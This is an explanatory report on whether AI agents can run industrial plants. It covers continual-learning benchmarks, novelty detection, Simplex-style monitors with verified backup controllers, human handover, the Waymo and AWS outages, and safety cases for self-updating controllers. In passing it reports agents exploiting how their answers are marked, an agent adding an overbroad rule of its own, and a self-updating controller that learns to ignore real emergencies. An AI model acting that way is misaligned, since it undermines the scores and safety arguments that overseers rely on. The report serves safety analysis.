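An agent that retains what it learns should be a better operator in its tenth year than in its first. Ordinary benchmarks cannot show whether this happens, because they score each task separately, and a stronger model scores higher without learning anything from earlier tasks. Even a good result over a long series of related tasks may not come from learning. In one test, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 120 hands of poker against simple computer opponents and finished 340 big blinds ahead (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The same model finished 317 ahead when it began every hand with no memory of the others, so nearly all its winnings came from poker skills it already had, not from learning how its opponents played.

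### Measuring the gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 301 problems in six fields. In each field, the problems share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working on them.

| Field | Problems | What an agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 bugs in two programs | Where the relevant code is and how to test it |
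| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use but silent at the moment |
| Disease | 20 sets of patient data from five studies | Which traits predict survival across all the studies |
| Database | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean |
| Poker | 120 hands | How each of three opponents plays |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | How fast demand grows for each type of product |

Asawa and colleagues admitted a task only if agents started well below the best possible score, if a model could not know the structure its problems shared from training, and if earlier problems provided evidence useful for later ones. At least two of the team reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in the field judged whether it was realistic, whether early knowledge helped later, and whether performance should measurably improve. Each expert spent an average of about two hours per round.

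Each agent does the problems both with its accumulated experience and without it, starting afresh every time. The normalised gain is

G = (R₁ − R₀) / (M − R₀)

where R₁ is the average score with experience, R₀ is the average score without it, and M is the highest possible score. Anything that makes a problem easy for a particular model raises both R₁ and R₀, so it cancels out in the numerator. The denominator is the room left for improvement. Without it, an agent that started near the top would look like a poor learner.

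For example, in the database task an agent may run up to 15 trial queries before it answers a question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. Over 40 questions, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.05 with experience and 8.20 without, out of a possible 40. The normalised gain is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, which is (22.05 − 8.20)/(40 − 8.20), or 43.6 percent.

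Even a perfect learner would fall short of a 100 percent gain on this task, because that would require answering every question about an unfamiliar database without a single query. An agent that needed one query per question would have a gain of about 92 percent.

### A database that changes halfway

The database holds Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments in ten tables. Nobody tells the agent what the abbreviated names mean, so it has to find out that "g2" stands for electronics and "vrf" for a verified purchase. It also has to discover that electronics prices are in cents while the others are in dollars. Some of the data is misleading, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30 percent of the office products. An agent that remembers these facts needs one query to answer question 8, which is about the number of verified purchases in electronics,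 while an agent without memory needs two or three.

After question 20, a migration alters the database, and the agent has to notice this itself. The migration removes some rows from a table of musical instruments, gives the table a new name ending in "legacy", and adds a new table to replace it. A query that uses the old name fails, so the agent finds out that something has changed. The change to electronics prices is harder to notice. The migration adds a column of updated prices but keeps the old column, so the old query still runs and returns an outdated price.

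The same could happen in a plant. If engineers installed a new temperature sensor and left the old one connected, an agent that relied on its notes would keep reading the old one, with no visible sign of a fault.

Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

Agents also made the opposite mistake. In the sales task, one agent gave its latest result more weight than everything it had seen of the New York market before. It had first decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame there, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years.

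Asawa and colleagues separate the reuse of old knowledge from the learning of new knowledge by dividing each task into stretches in which conditions stay similar. On the first problem of a stretch, an agent has only its earlier knowledge to rely on, so they count the gain on these problems as stability. They count the gain on all the other problems as plasticity. Suppose one problem in ten opens a new stretch, experience adds 0.3 to the score on those problems and 0.2 on the rest, and the room for improvement is 0.8. Stability is then 0.1 × 0.3/0.8, or about 4 percent, and plasticity is 0.9 × 0.2/0.8, or about 22 percent. The two add up to the normalised gain.

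An agent that misapplies old knowledge has negative stability, but it can still show a good overall gain if it recovers quickly. In a plant, that recovery could come too late, because the first problem after a change may cause an accident. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad reused old knowledge best but took in new information less well.

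### How much the agents gained

The best agent had a normalised gain of 25.4 percent, averaged over the six tasks. It was Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in its input. Two models were tested with several ways of keeping experience:

| Method | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Developer's own coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | 7.8% |
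| Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | – | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for the notepad and the playbook, but with the same model, Mem0 gained as much as the full history. The uncertainty is also large, at about 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

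Experience sometimes made performance worse. With a notepad for recording its conclusions, Sonnet 4.6 finished the poker match 115 big blinds ahead, about 200 fewer than it won with no memory.

The sequences have between 12 and 120 problems, whereas an operator works thousands of shifts. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that change a model's weights, and the models they tested date from early 2026. *Continual Learning Bench*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, still had the same models at the top in July 2026, with a best gain of 24.1 percent.

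### Four later benchmarks

Four benchmarks from later in 2026 use other kinds of task, and three of them include newer models. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in a fixed order in each of five fields, including law and healthcare. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 text games written for the benchmark, with hidden rules that are hard to guess. In one game, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional jobs, from accounting to chip design, each with five levels that agents must pass in order. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) had agents build prediction models, some for electricity data, with 30 minutes for each.

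| Benchmark | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | The same tasks with and without earlier experience | Average score rose from 0.46 to 0.54 out of 1 |
| Li and colleagues | The last rounds of a game with the first | Gains of 9 to 25 points across 11 models |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | One attempt per level with two attempts and feedback | Median rise of 5.3 points in levels passed |
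| Qin and colleagues | The same tasks with and without earlier experience | Search score rose by 3 to 21 points, final result changed by −0.9 to +7.6 |

*Continual Learning Exam* provides the weakest evidence about learning, because a hint and a second attempt would help even an agent that forgot everything afterwards. Its developers acknowledge that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require another run, with the agent reset before each job. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 percent of levels with one attempt and 47.7 percent with two. With two attempts, it passed the first level in 86 percent of jobs and all five levels in 23 percent. The lower rate for all five levels does not show a failure to learn, because an agent that fails one level cannot try the next.

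Scores can also rise over several rounds of a game by chance. Li and colleagues therefore ran two models with no memory of earlier rounds. Opus 5 got 5.1 points worse over the rounds, and Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points. With the full history of earlier rounds in their input, the same models improved by 11.4 and 16.9 points respectively, so most of the improvement must have come from experience.

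### Where the results agree and conflict

In general, the benchmarks show that an agent can benefit from experience without any change to its weights, and that elaborate memory often adds little to a plain history. Guan and colleagues tested this directly with two models in three fields. The average score was 0.469 without experience, 0.585 with the plain history and feedback, and 0.582 when the agent also maintained a library of written skills. The library helped with tasks that required an exact answer or a fixed procedure, but the plain history usually did better on open-ended tasks.

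In Li and colleagues' games, the plain history was the best of six methods for Kimi K3. For Opus 5, EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each round, had higher average and peak scores. But after one combination of ingredients failed to make a gem, EvoTest added a rule against many other combinations, one of which would have worked. An agent that still has the original record can reconsider such a rule.

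These results favour plain histories partly because the tests are short. A plant's log would soon exceed a model's input limit, so the plant's operators would have to use summaries or retrieval. They need to know which way of shortening the record works best when the agent can still look up the original.

The benchmarks conflict on whether experience improves agents' results or only helps agents reach them faster. Qin and colleagues measured search speed by averaging the best score so far over the full 30 minutes. If two agents both find a solution worth 0.8, one after 3 minutes and the other after 12, their averages are 0.8 × 27/30 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 18/30 = 0.48, even though their final scores are the same. Experienced agents led by 24 points after a quarter of the time but by only 1.2 points at the deadline, because the others had nearly caught up through trial and error. Only Sonnet 4.6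 had a clearly better final result with experience.

Part of this conflict comes from the scoring. Asawa and colleagues award points for using few steps in the database and software tasks, so a faster agent scores higher by definition. In Guan and colleagues' tests, some of the gain may come from learning how the marking works. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex raised its share of exactly correct short answers from 32 to 86 percent, which seems a larger gain than learning about medicine from 100 tasks could explain. In a plant emergency, speed may be the more important measure anyway, because an agent that finds the right action in the first quarter of the time available is much more useful than one that finds it just before the trip.

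Stronger models seem to need experience less in some tests and to use it better in others. In Qin and colleagues' study, Opus 5 started from a high level and did 0.9 points worse with experience, while the weaker Sonnet 4.6 did 7.6 points better. In Li and colleagues' games, the strongest models improved by 23 or 24 points and the small GPT-5 Mini by only 9. A likely explanation is that strong models can already build prediction models without practice, but any model has to discover through play that stealing lunches leads to promotion. Running a plant involves both general skills and facts specific to the site. A stronger model would probably need little practice with the general behaviour of distillation columns, but would still have to learn which of a particular plant's valves leaks.

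The software around the model also affects how much an agent improves. In the games, Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points with OpenCode, a general coding agent, and by 27.1 points with Claude Code. A plant that changed this software might therefore lose some of the agent's ability to learn, even if it kept the model and all its records.

Several of the studies confirm that agents apply old lessons too widely. In one comparison, Li and colleagues changed the characters or layout of a game in every round but kept its rules. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points a round to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. The weaker learners sometimes kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed, because they had remembered what worked without working out why.

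Qin and colleagues found something similar with energy data. They gave agents notes from earlier work on either the same kind of problem or unrelated problems. With the relevant notes, three of the four models produced a better first solution but then searched less efficiently. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 kept using a weaker type of prediction model because its notes were very specific.

### From databases and games to a plant

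Some of this should carry over fairly directly to plants. An agent new to a refinery has to learn what thousands of sensor labels mean, which documents are out of date and how the maintenance crew records its work. This is much like learning an unfamiliar database, and a 43.6 percent gain on such a task would be useful. *Continual Learning Exam* also includes tasks similar to an engineer's work, such as diagnosing a faulty counter in a processor and later tracing the same bug in older chips.

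Operating the plant is different, mainly because of the feedback. In the sales task, an agent's five-year forecast was scored immediately, although a real shop would have to wait five years. In the patient studies, agents received no scores and had to check each study against the others. Claude Code had a normalised gain of 65 percent in sales, but did slightly worse with experience than without it in the patient studies, where no agent found the pattern that the experts considered learnable. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But plant data resemble the patient studies more, with partial measurements, misleading correlations and nobody to score the answers.

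Mistakes in these tests also do little harm, as in ARC-AGI-3, so agents can learn by trial and error in a way that operators could not allow in a plant. Agents would probably hold on to outdated beliefs more in a plant, because an agent that persists after being told it is wrong is unlikely to correct itself unprompted.

Li and colleagues also compared agents with people, which is rare in this field. They recruited 21 to 30 students for each game. The best student's highest score averaged 84.3, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, but choosing the best of more than 20 people favours the human side, and the five best students averaged 75.1. People also varied their approach more than agents did. After a poor round, the top three students set a new personal best in the next round 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for agents. The study doesn't show how an agent would compare with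 an operator who has worked at one plant for 20 years.

### The missing industrial test

None of the five benchmarks has an agent operate a plant over time. A suitable test could start from a simulator such as the Tennessee Eastman process and give each copy of the plant its own random quirks, which would not be in any model's training data. For example, a gauge might freeze on cold nights, a valve leak when closed, and a label in the documents be wrong. The agent would run the plant for several simulated years, until the log was too long to fit in its input. Most process upsets would clear up without intervention, and the harm from some of the agent's bad habits would appear only months later.

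Partway through, a simulated maintenance crew would replace the leaking valve and move a sensor. It would record one change but forget to record the other. The sensor would keep giving plausible readings, like the old price column in the database.

At intervals, researchers would save the state of the plant and replay the same event with four controllers:

- the agent with all its experience of the plant
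- the same agent with no experience
- the same agent with the records of a different plant
- a human operator who has practised on this plant

The gain from experience is the difference in performance between the agent with all its experience and the agent with none. Testing the agent with another plant's records would show how much of that gain comes from general practice and how much from knowledge of this plant. The test would need separate scores for events the agent has met before, events for which a change has made an old lesson false, and combinations of quirks it has met only one at a time. A single average could hide the fact that an agent handles routine events well and fails at everything else. The test should also penalize every controller for needless interventions.

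The test would have to be large. To show reliably that experience raises the success rate from 70 to 80 percent, researchers would need about 290 events with experience and 290 without, if the events were independent. At 20 test events per simulated plant, that means about 15 plants, and more in practice, because events in the same plant would not be fully independent. The same test could evaluate methods that change a model's weights as well as those that use notes and histories, since it measures only how well the plant runs.

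## Can an autonomous system tell that it is out of its depth and hand over in time?

An AI system that learns slowly, or not at all, might still be safe if it could recognise an unfamiliar situation and stop or call for help. It would need a way to detect novelty early enough, a fallback that keeps the plant safe in the meantime, and people who are ready to take over.

### How a detector scores a reading

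A novelty detector turns each input into a number and raises an alarm if the number crosses a threshold. One common kind uses the output of a fault classifier. The classifier gives each possible diagnosis a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If "healthy", "leak" and "blockage" score 4, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 94 percent. If they score 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the highest is only 40 percent, and a detector with a threshold of 70 percent flags the reading as unfamiliar.

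Another kind measures how far an input lies from the training data, usually with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how variables normally move together. Suppose a vessel's temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.9, and x and y are their distances from average in standard deviations. The squared distance is

d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

If the temperature and pressure are both 2 above average, d² is about 4. If the temperature is 2 above and the pressure 2 below, d² is 80, although neither value is unusual by itself. The fire officer in the quiet house reacted to this kind of mismatch. With neural networks, engineers usually apply the formula to the network's internal signals instead of the raw measurements.

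Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures novelty. A low top probability means that the classifier cannot choose between its labels, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous inputs. A large distance means that the internal signals are unusual, but a network only learns signals that help it tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs produced much the same signals as the cats. The distance score was barely better than guessing at separating the dogs from the classes used in training (0.537, where guessing scores 0.5).

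They also trained a separate classifier on signals from both familiar and new images, although a real detector would not have the new images in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate familiar from new images in the harder sets, so no method that uses those signals can remove all of the error. Restricting the distance to the most informative signals improved the scores by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the signals that worked best for one kind of novelty worked worse for others, so a plant's engineers would have to know what the unforeseen event looked like before they could choose which signals to use.

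Detectors based on physical laws, such as the material balances in Alhazmi's software, avoid some of this because they don't depend on which faults a network has learned to tell apart. But they can only detect events that disturb the balance they check.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any training method could solve the problem in general. They count detection as learnable if, as the training data grow, a method's error approaches the lowest error any detector of the chosen type could achieve. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and new conditions under consideration, even though it trains only on familiar ones.

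Researchers have proved that no method can detect unfamiliar inputs in the most general case, because new inputs may look exactly like familiar ones. For example, if a tank's gauge sticks at a normal reading, a detector that sees only that reading cannot tell that the gauge has failed. Measuring the flows in and out of the tank would reveal the failure, so a new sensor may help more than a better algorithm.

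Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. If a reactor's records stop at 400 degrees, 410 degrees could be a normal summer temperature or the start of a new fault, and a detector trained on those records cannot tell which. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. It also proves that detection is learnable under certain conditions, for example when new images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

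Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that detection is learnable if every new input lies at least some known distance from every familiar one. If that distance is 5 degrees, for example, a detector can accept any temperature within 5 degrees of a recorded one and flag the rest. It never misses a new event, and its false alarms become rarer as records accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, as the readings of a working plant do, the detector needs only a limited number of records.

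Some emergencies would satisfy this assumption, such as the tsunami at Fukushima Daini, which put the pump buildings in a state far from anything in their records. Gradual drift would violate it, because a valve that wears away over six years passes through every stage between sound and leaking, which leaves no gap for the detector to use. If engineers regularly retrain the detector on recent data, it will also learn to classify the worn valve as normal.

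### Too many false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when new events are rare. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula for precision, the share of alarms that are genuine:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the share of checks that coincide with a new event, TPR is the share of new events that the detector catches, and FPR is the share of ordinary checks that set it off. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, TPR is 99 percent and FPR is 1 percent. A million checks then include 100 new events, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for each true one, so the precision is about 1 percent.

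If the detector runs once a minute, the plant has a new event about once a week and a false alarm about 14 times a day. Operators would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be genuine. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects computer intrusions. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still raised false alarms on around 1 in 100 ordinary events, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000.

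Average accuracy is a misleading way to compare detectors. A detector that never raises an alarm is useless, yet it is wrong in only 1 check out of 10,000, while the one described above is wrong in about 100.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the system respond only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur in only 1 of 10,000 pairs of checks. But their causes, such as a badly calibrated sensor, often last for hours, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays the handover. A better approach is to match the response to the alarm's reliability. Most plants could tolerate fourteen automatic requests a day for a second measurement, but not fourteen shutdowns.

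### A simple controller in reserve

A fallback can also protect the plant without detecting that the situation is new. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that engineers cannot verify runs the plant, with a simple, verified controller in reserve. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but unverified, and the other is slow but proven correct. A verified checker stops the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items, and tests whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, no matter who or what did the fast sorting.

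A monitor often cannot tell whether a control command is correct, because the command's effects have not happened yet. Instead, it checks whether the backup could still control the system afterwards, as safety filters in reinforcement learning do. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the 747 laws can handle.

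This range is smaller than the set of conditions that look safe now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car approaching a wall. The car breaks no rule until it hits the wall, but long before that it may be going too fast to stop. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking rate. At 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres a second every second, it needs 25 metres. If the monitor checks every half second, the car travels 10 metres between checks, so the monitor has to brake at the first check that finds the wall less than 35 metres away.

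On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car needs 50 metres to stop. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure starts braking 35 metres from the wall at best, and the car hits it at about 11 metres a second. Every component worked as designed, but the model of the road was wrong. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model.

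Simplex therefore protects much better against a bad controller than against an unforeseen change in the plant. Hobbs and colleagues give a good example of what it can do. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this without detecting why the pilot had stopped flying, but it relied on correct information about where the ground was and how the aircraft would respond, neither of which had changed.

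Before installing such a system, engineers have to specify the limits, the simple backup controller, the states from which it can recover, and the time it needs. They also need sensors that show the plant's true state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so a neural network can serve as the backup. The checks still have to predict where an action will lead, which the validator in Alhazmi's chemical plant study sometimes failed to do.

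Simplex could also let developers replace the AI without repeating the safety argument, because safety would depend only on the monitor and the backup. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that nobody had stated precisely when this holds, and that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates conditions necessary for it.

### Are the people ready?

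As Bainbridge warned, automation takes away the practice that operators need in order to take over. If operators handle 100 upsets a year and an AI system starts handling 99 of them, each operator may go years without handling one.

Recent evidence of this loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The fall is still a warning for control rooms, because the doctors remained active throughout and had used the AI for only a few months.

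Mental skills may fade faster than manual skills. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Someone taking over a plant from an AI system would first need the equivalents of these mental skills.

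The same concern arises in offshore drilling, where a crew cannot switch everything off because it still has to control the pressure in the well. Havtil, Norway's regulator for offshore safety, describes research on automated drilling by Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the research institute NORCE. The researchers propose Safe Mode Management, in which the system moves into a temporary safe state before it hands over. This gives the driller time to understand the situation instead of having to take over a moving operation at once.

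Mihai and colleagues also describe three hypothetical cases. In the first, an autonomous system acts on uncertain data, and the driller has too little insight into its decisions to step in promptly. In the second, an operator supervising an AI system that controls well pressure loses track of the situation because the system does not show clearly enough what its decisions are based on. In the third, a planning tool built on a language model makes errors that its users miss because they do not understand its limits. The cases suggest that a handover should include the action under way, the data behind it, and how uncertain those data are, though they do not show how often such failures happen. Mihai and colleagues add that too much information would be counterproductive.

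A handover works only if there is enough time to detect the problem, understand it and act on it before harm occurs. In the chemical plant simulation, about three hours passed between the first alarm and the trip, which would have given an operator a fair chance to intervene. The cascade in the Iberian blackout took only 24 seconds, and a legal duty to keep a human overseer would not have lengthened that time.

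### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and switched off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), it had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that a choice is safe. This had worked in smaller power cuts.

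On the day of a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, so they had the skill to do it. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in streets that were already congested. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze mid-ride and videos of several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

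Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how many people were answering them, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, they receive five requests a minute and easily keep up. If a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes.

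Stopping is usually close to safe for a single car, but many stopped cars can block a street. Some robotaxis also blocked one another, according to a commentary published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

Waymo recovered by withdrawing the whole fleet in the area. City officials were urging people to stay off the streets, so the company paused service there, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate more closely with the city and update its training for first responders.

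Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small. Giving the cars more context is a reasonable correction for power cuts. But another event that triggers requests from many cars at once, such as a flood, could fill the queue again, and a mobile network failure could stop requests from getting through at all. Reducing the number of requests also removes a check when a car's software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

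### AWS and the empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from its data centres. On the night of 19 October 2025, its main group of data centres in Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that manages the database's DNS records, which give other computers the addresses they need to reach it.

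One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the lists. AWS had placed the copies in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed. Before applying a list, each copy checks that the list is newer than the one in use.

That night, one Enactor passed this check but then had unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old list, which was now in use. This removed every address for the database and left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair. AWS had planned for the loss of a copy, but not for two working copies interfering with each other.

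| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS records as the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the server managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | The managers have regained contact with all servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off a faulty automatic failover |
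| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers normally again |

Repairing the record took less than three hours, but the consequences lasted much longer. Programs that manage the physical servers hold a lease on each one, a temporary claim they must keep renewing. They could not renew the leases without the database, so the leases gradually expired. When the database came back, the managers tried to renew so many leases at once that they got stuck, because requests expired before they could be processed and had to rejoin the queue. For example, if a manager can process 100 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes, it can clear a queue of 500. In a queue of 5,000, every request it reaches after the first five minutes has already expired and has to be queued again.

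AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the managers, which emptied the queues. New servers then came into use before their network connections were ready, so health checks on the equipment that distributes traffic alternated between failing and passing. In response, another automatic safeguard made things worse by taking healthy capacity out of service until engineers stopped it.

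The outage also made it harder to get help. The engineers first had to repair some of their own internal tools, and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but one of its account systems returned invalid data, which locked out legitimate users. The site was designed to bypass that system only if it failed to respond, so the invalid data did not trigger the bypass.

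AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect lists. It also announced a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove, a new test of the server managers' recovery, and better control of incoming work when queues are long. The recovery test is perhaps the most useful of these for other operators, because a system that has never restarted everything at once may have faults that do not appear in normal operation.

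### When every unit needs help at once

Both companies' arrangements suited isolated problems. Suppose each of 1,000 machines needs help 0.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, five need help at any moment, and more than 15 need it less than 0.01 percent of the time, so a team of 15 would seem more than enough. But if a single event leaves a fifth of the machines needing help, 200 need it at once, and the companies could not foresee this from the records of ordinary days.

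AI would make such events more likely if many plants used the same model. A situation that one copy could not handle would probably defeat the others too, so they might all hand over at once or all fail to detect the problem. The nuclear industry already treats identical software as a hazard. *GURU* (2026) reports that operating experience there points to software faults shared by every copy as the main way several digital systems fail together, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A grid operator could likewise choose a backup controller that does not share the main model's training data or simulator.

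Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive, and most of them would have little to do and would lose their skill. Lengthening the time each machine can safely wait, as Safe Mode Management is meant to do, would help more, as would giving the helpers a view of the whole system so that they can deal with the most dangerous cases first. The helpers also need power, communications and tools that do not depend on the system in trouble. Companies could test these measures in a drill in which every machine requests help at once, and compare the longest wait with the shortest time that any machine can safely wait.

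## Can a system that keeps learning be approved for safety-critical work?

Before an AI system takes over a critical task, its developers usually have to convince an assessor that it is safe enough. Much of their evidence comes from tests of one particular version. If the system keeps learning once it is in use, it will soon differ from the tested version.

### One controller before and after an update

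A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. For example, a safety case might cover a learned controller that cuts the feed to a reactor when it predicts that the pressure will exceed a limit. In this example, the plant needs the controller to do this about once a year, and the assessor will accept one failure in 100 such emergencies.

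| Claim | Evidence | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know which situations are dangerous | Hazard analysis of the reactor | Still valid |
| The feed valve closes on command | Valve tests | Still valid |
| The controller responds within two seconds | Timing tests | Still valid if the network is the same size |
| The controller makes the right decision 99 times in 100 | 300 varied simulated emergencies without a failure | Applies only to the old version |

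By the rule of three, 300 runs are just enough to support the last claim with 95 percent confidence. If the controller then cuts the feed needlessly a few times and learns from this to tolerate short surges in pressure, it may also learn to tolerate the start of a real emergency.

A quick check might not reveal this. If the update raised the failure rate to 2 percent, the new version would still pass 30 fresh runs about 55 percent of the time. It would pass 300 only about 0.2 percent of the time, but a controller that updated itself nightly would need 300 new runs every night. Developers could not reuse the same runs, because keeping only the versions that passed would gradually select for versions that do well on those particular tests.

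They could argue instead that the update changed very little. If the old version fails in a share p of emergencies, and the new version acts differently in a share d of them, the new version fails in at most p + d. If p is 1 percent and d is 0.1 percent, this upper bound is 1.1 percent. After ten such updates it is 2 percent, twice the failure rate the assessor allowed. The bound rises even when the updates improve the controller, so learning can still weaken the safety case.

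Engineers also cannot retest only the part that changed. In ordinary software, they usually build and test the protection against each hazard separately. In a trained model, examples added to reduce one risk can alter the model's response to another. This warning comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and safety functions. India's Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

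### What safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. The equipment makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs publish the limits, to which the last column adds the number of tests that the rule of three would require:

| Level | Limit if needed at most once a year | Limit if needed more often | Failure-free tests for the first limit |
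|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 100,000 hours | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 1 million hours | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 million hours | 30,000 |

For a function that works continuously, demonstrating even SIL 1 would take 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, or about 34 years. Engineers therefore also rely on a disciplined design process, in which they write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code. Machine learning fits this process badly, because the training data largely take the place of a written specification.

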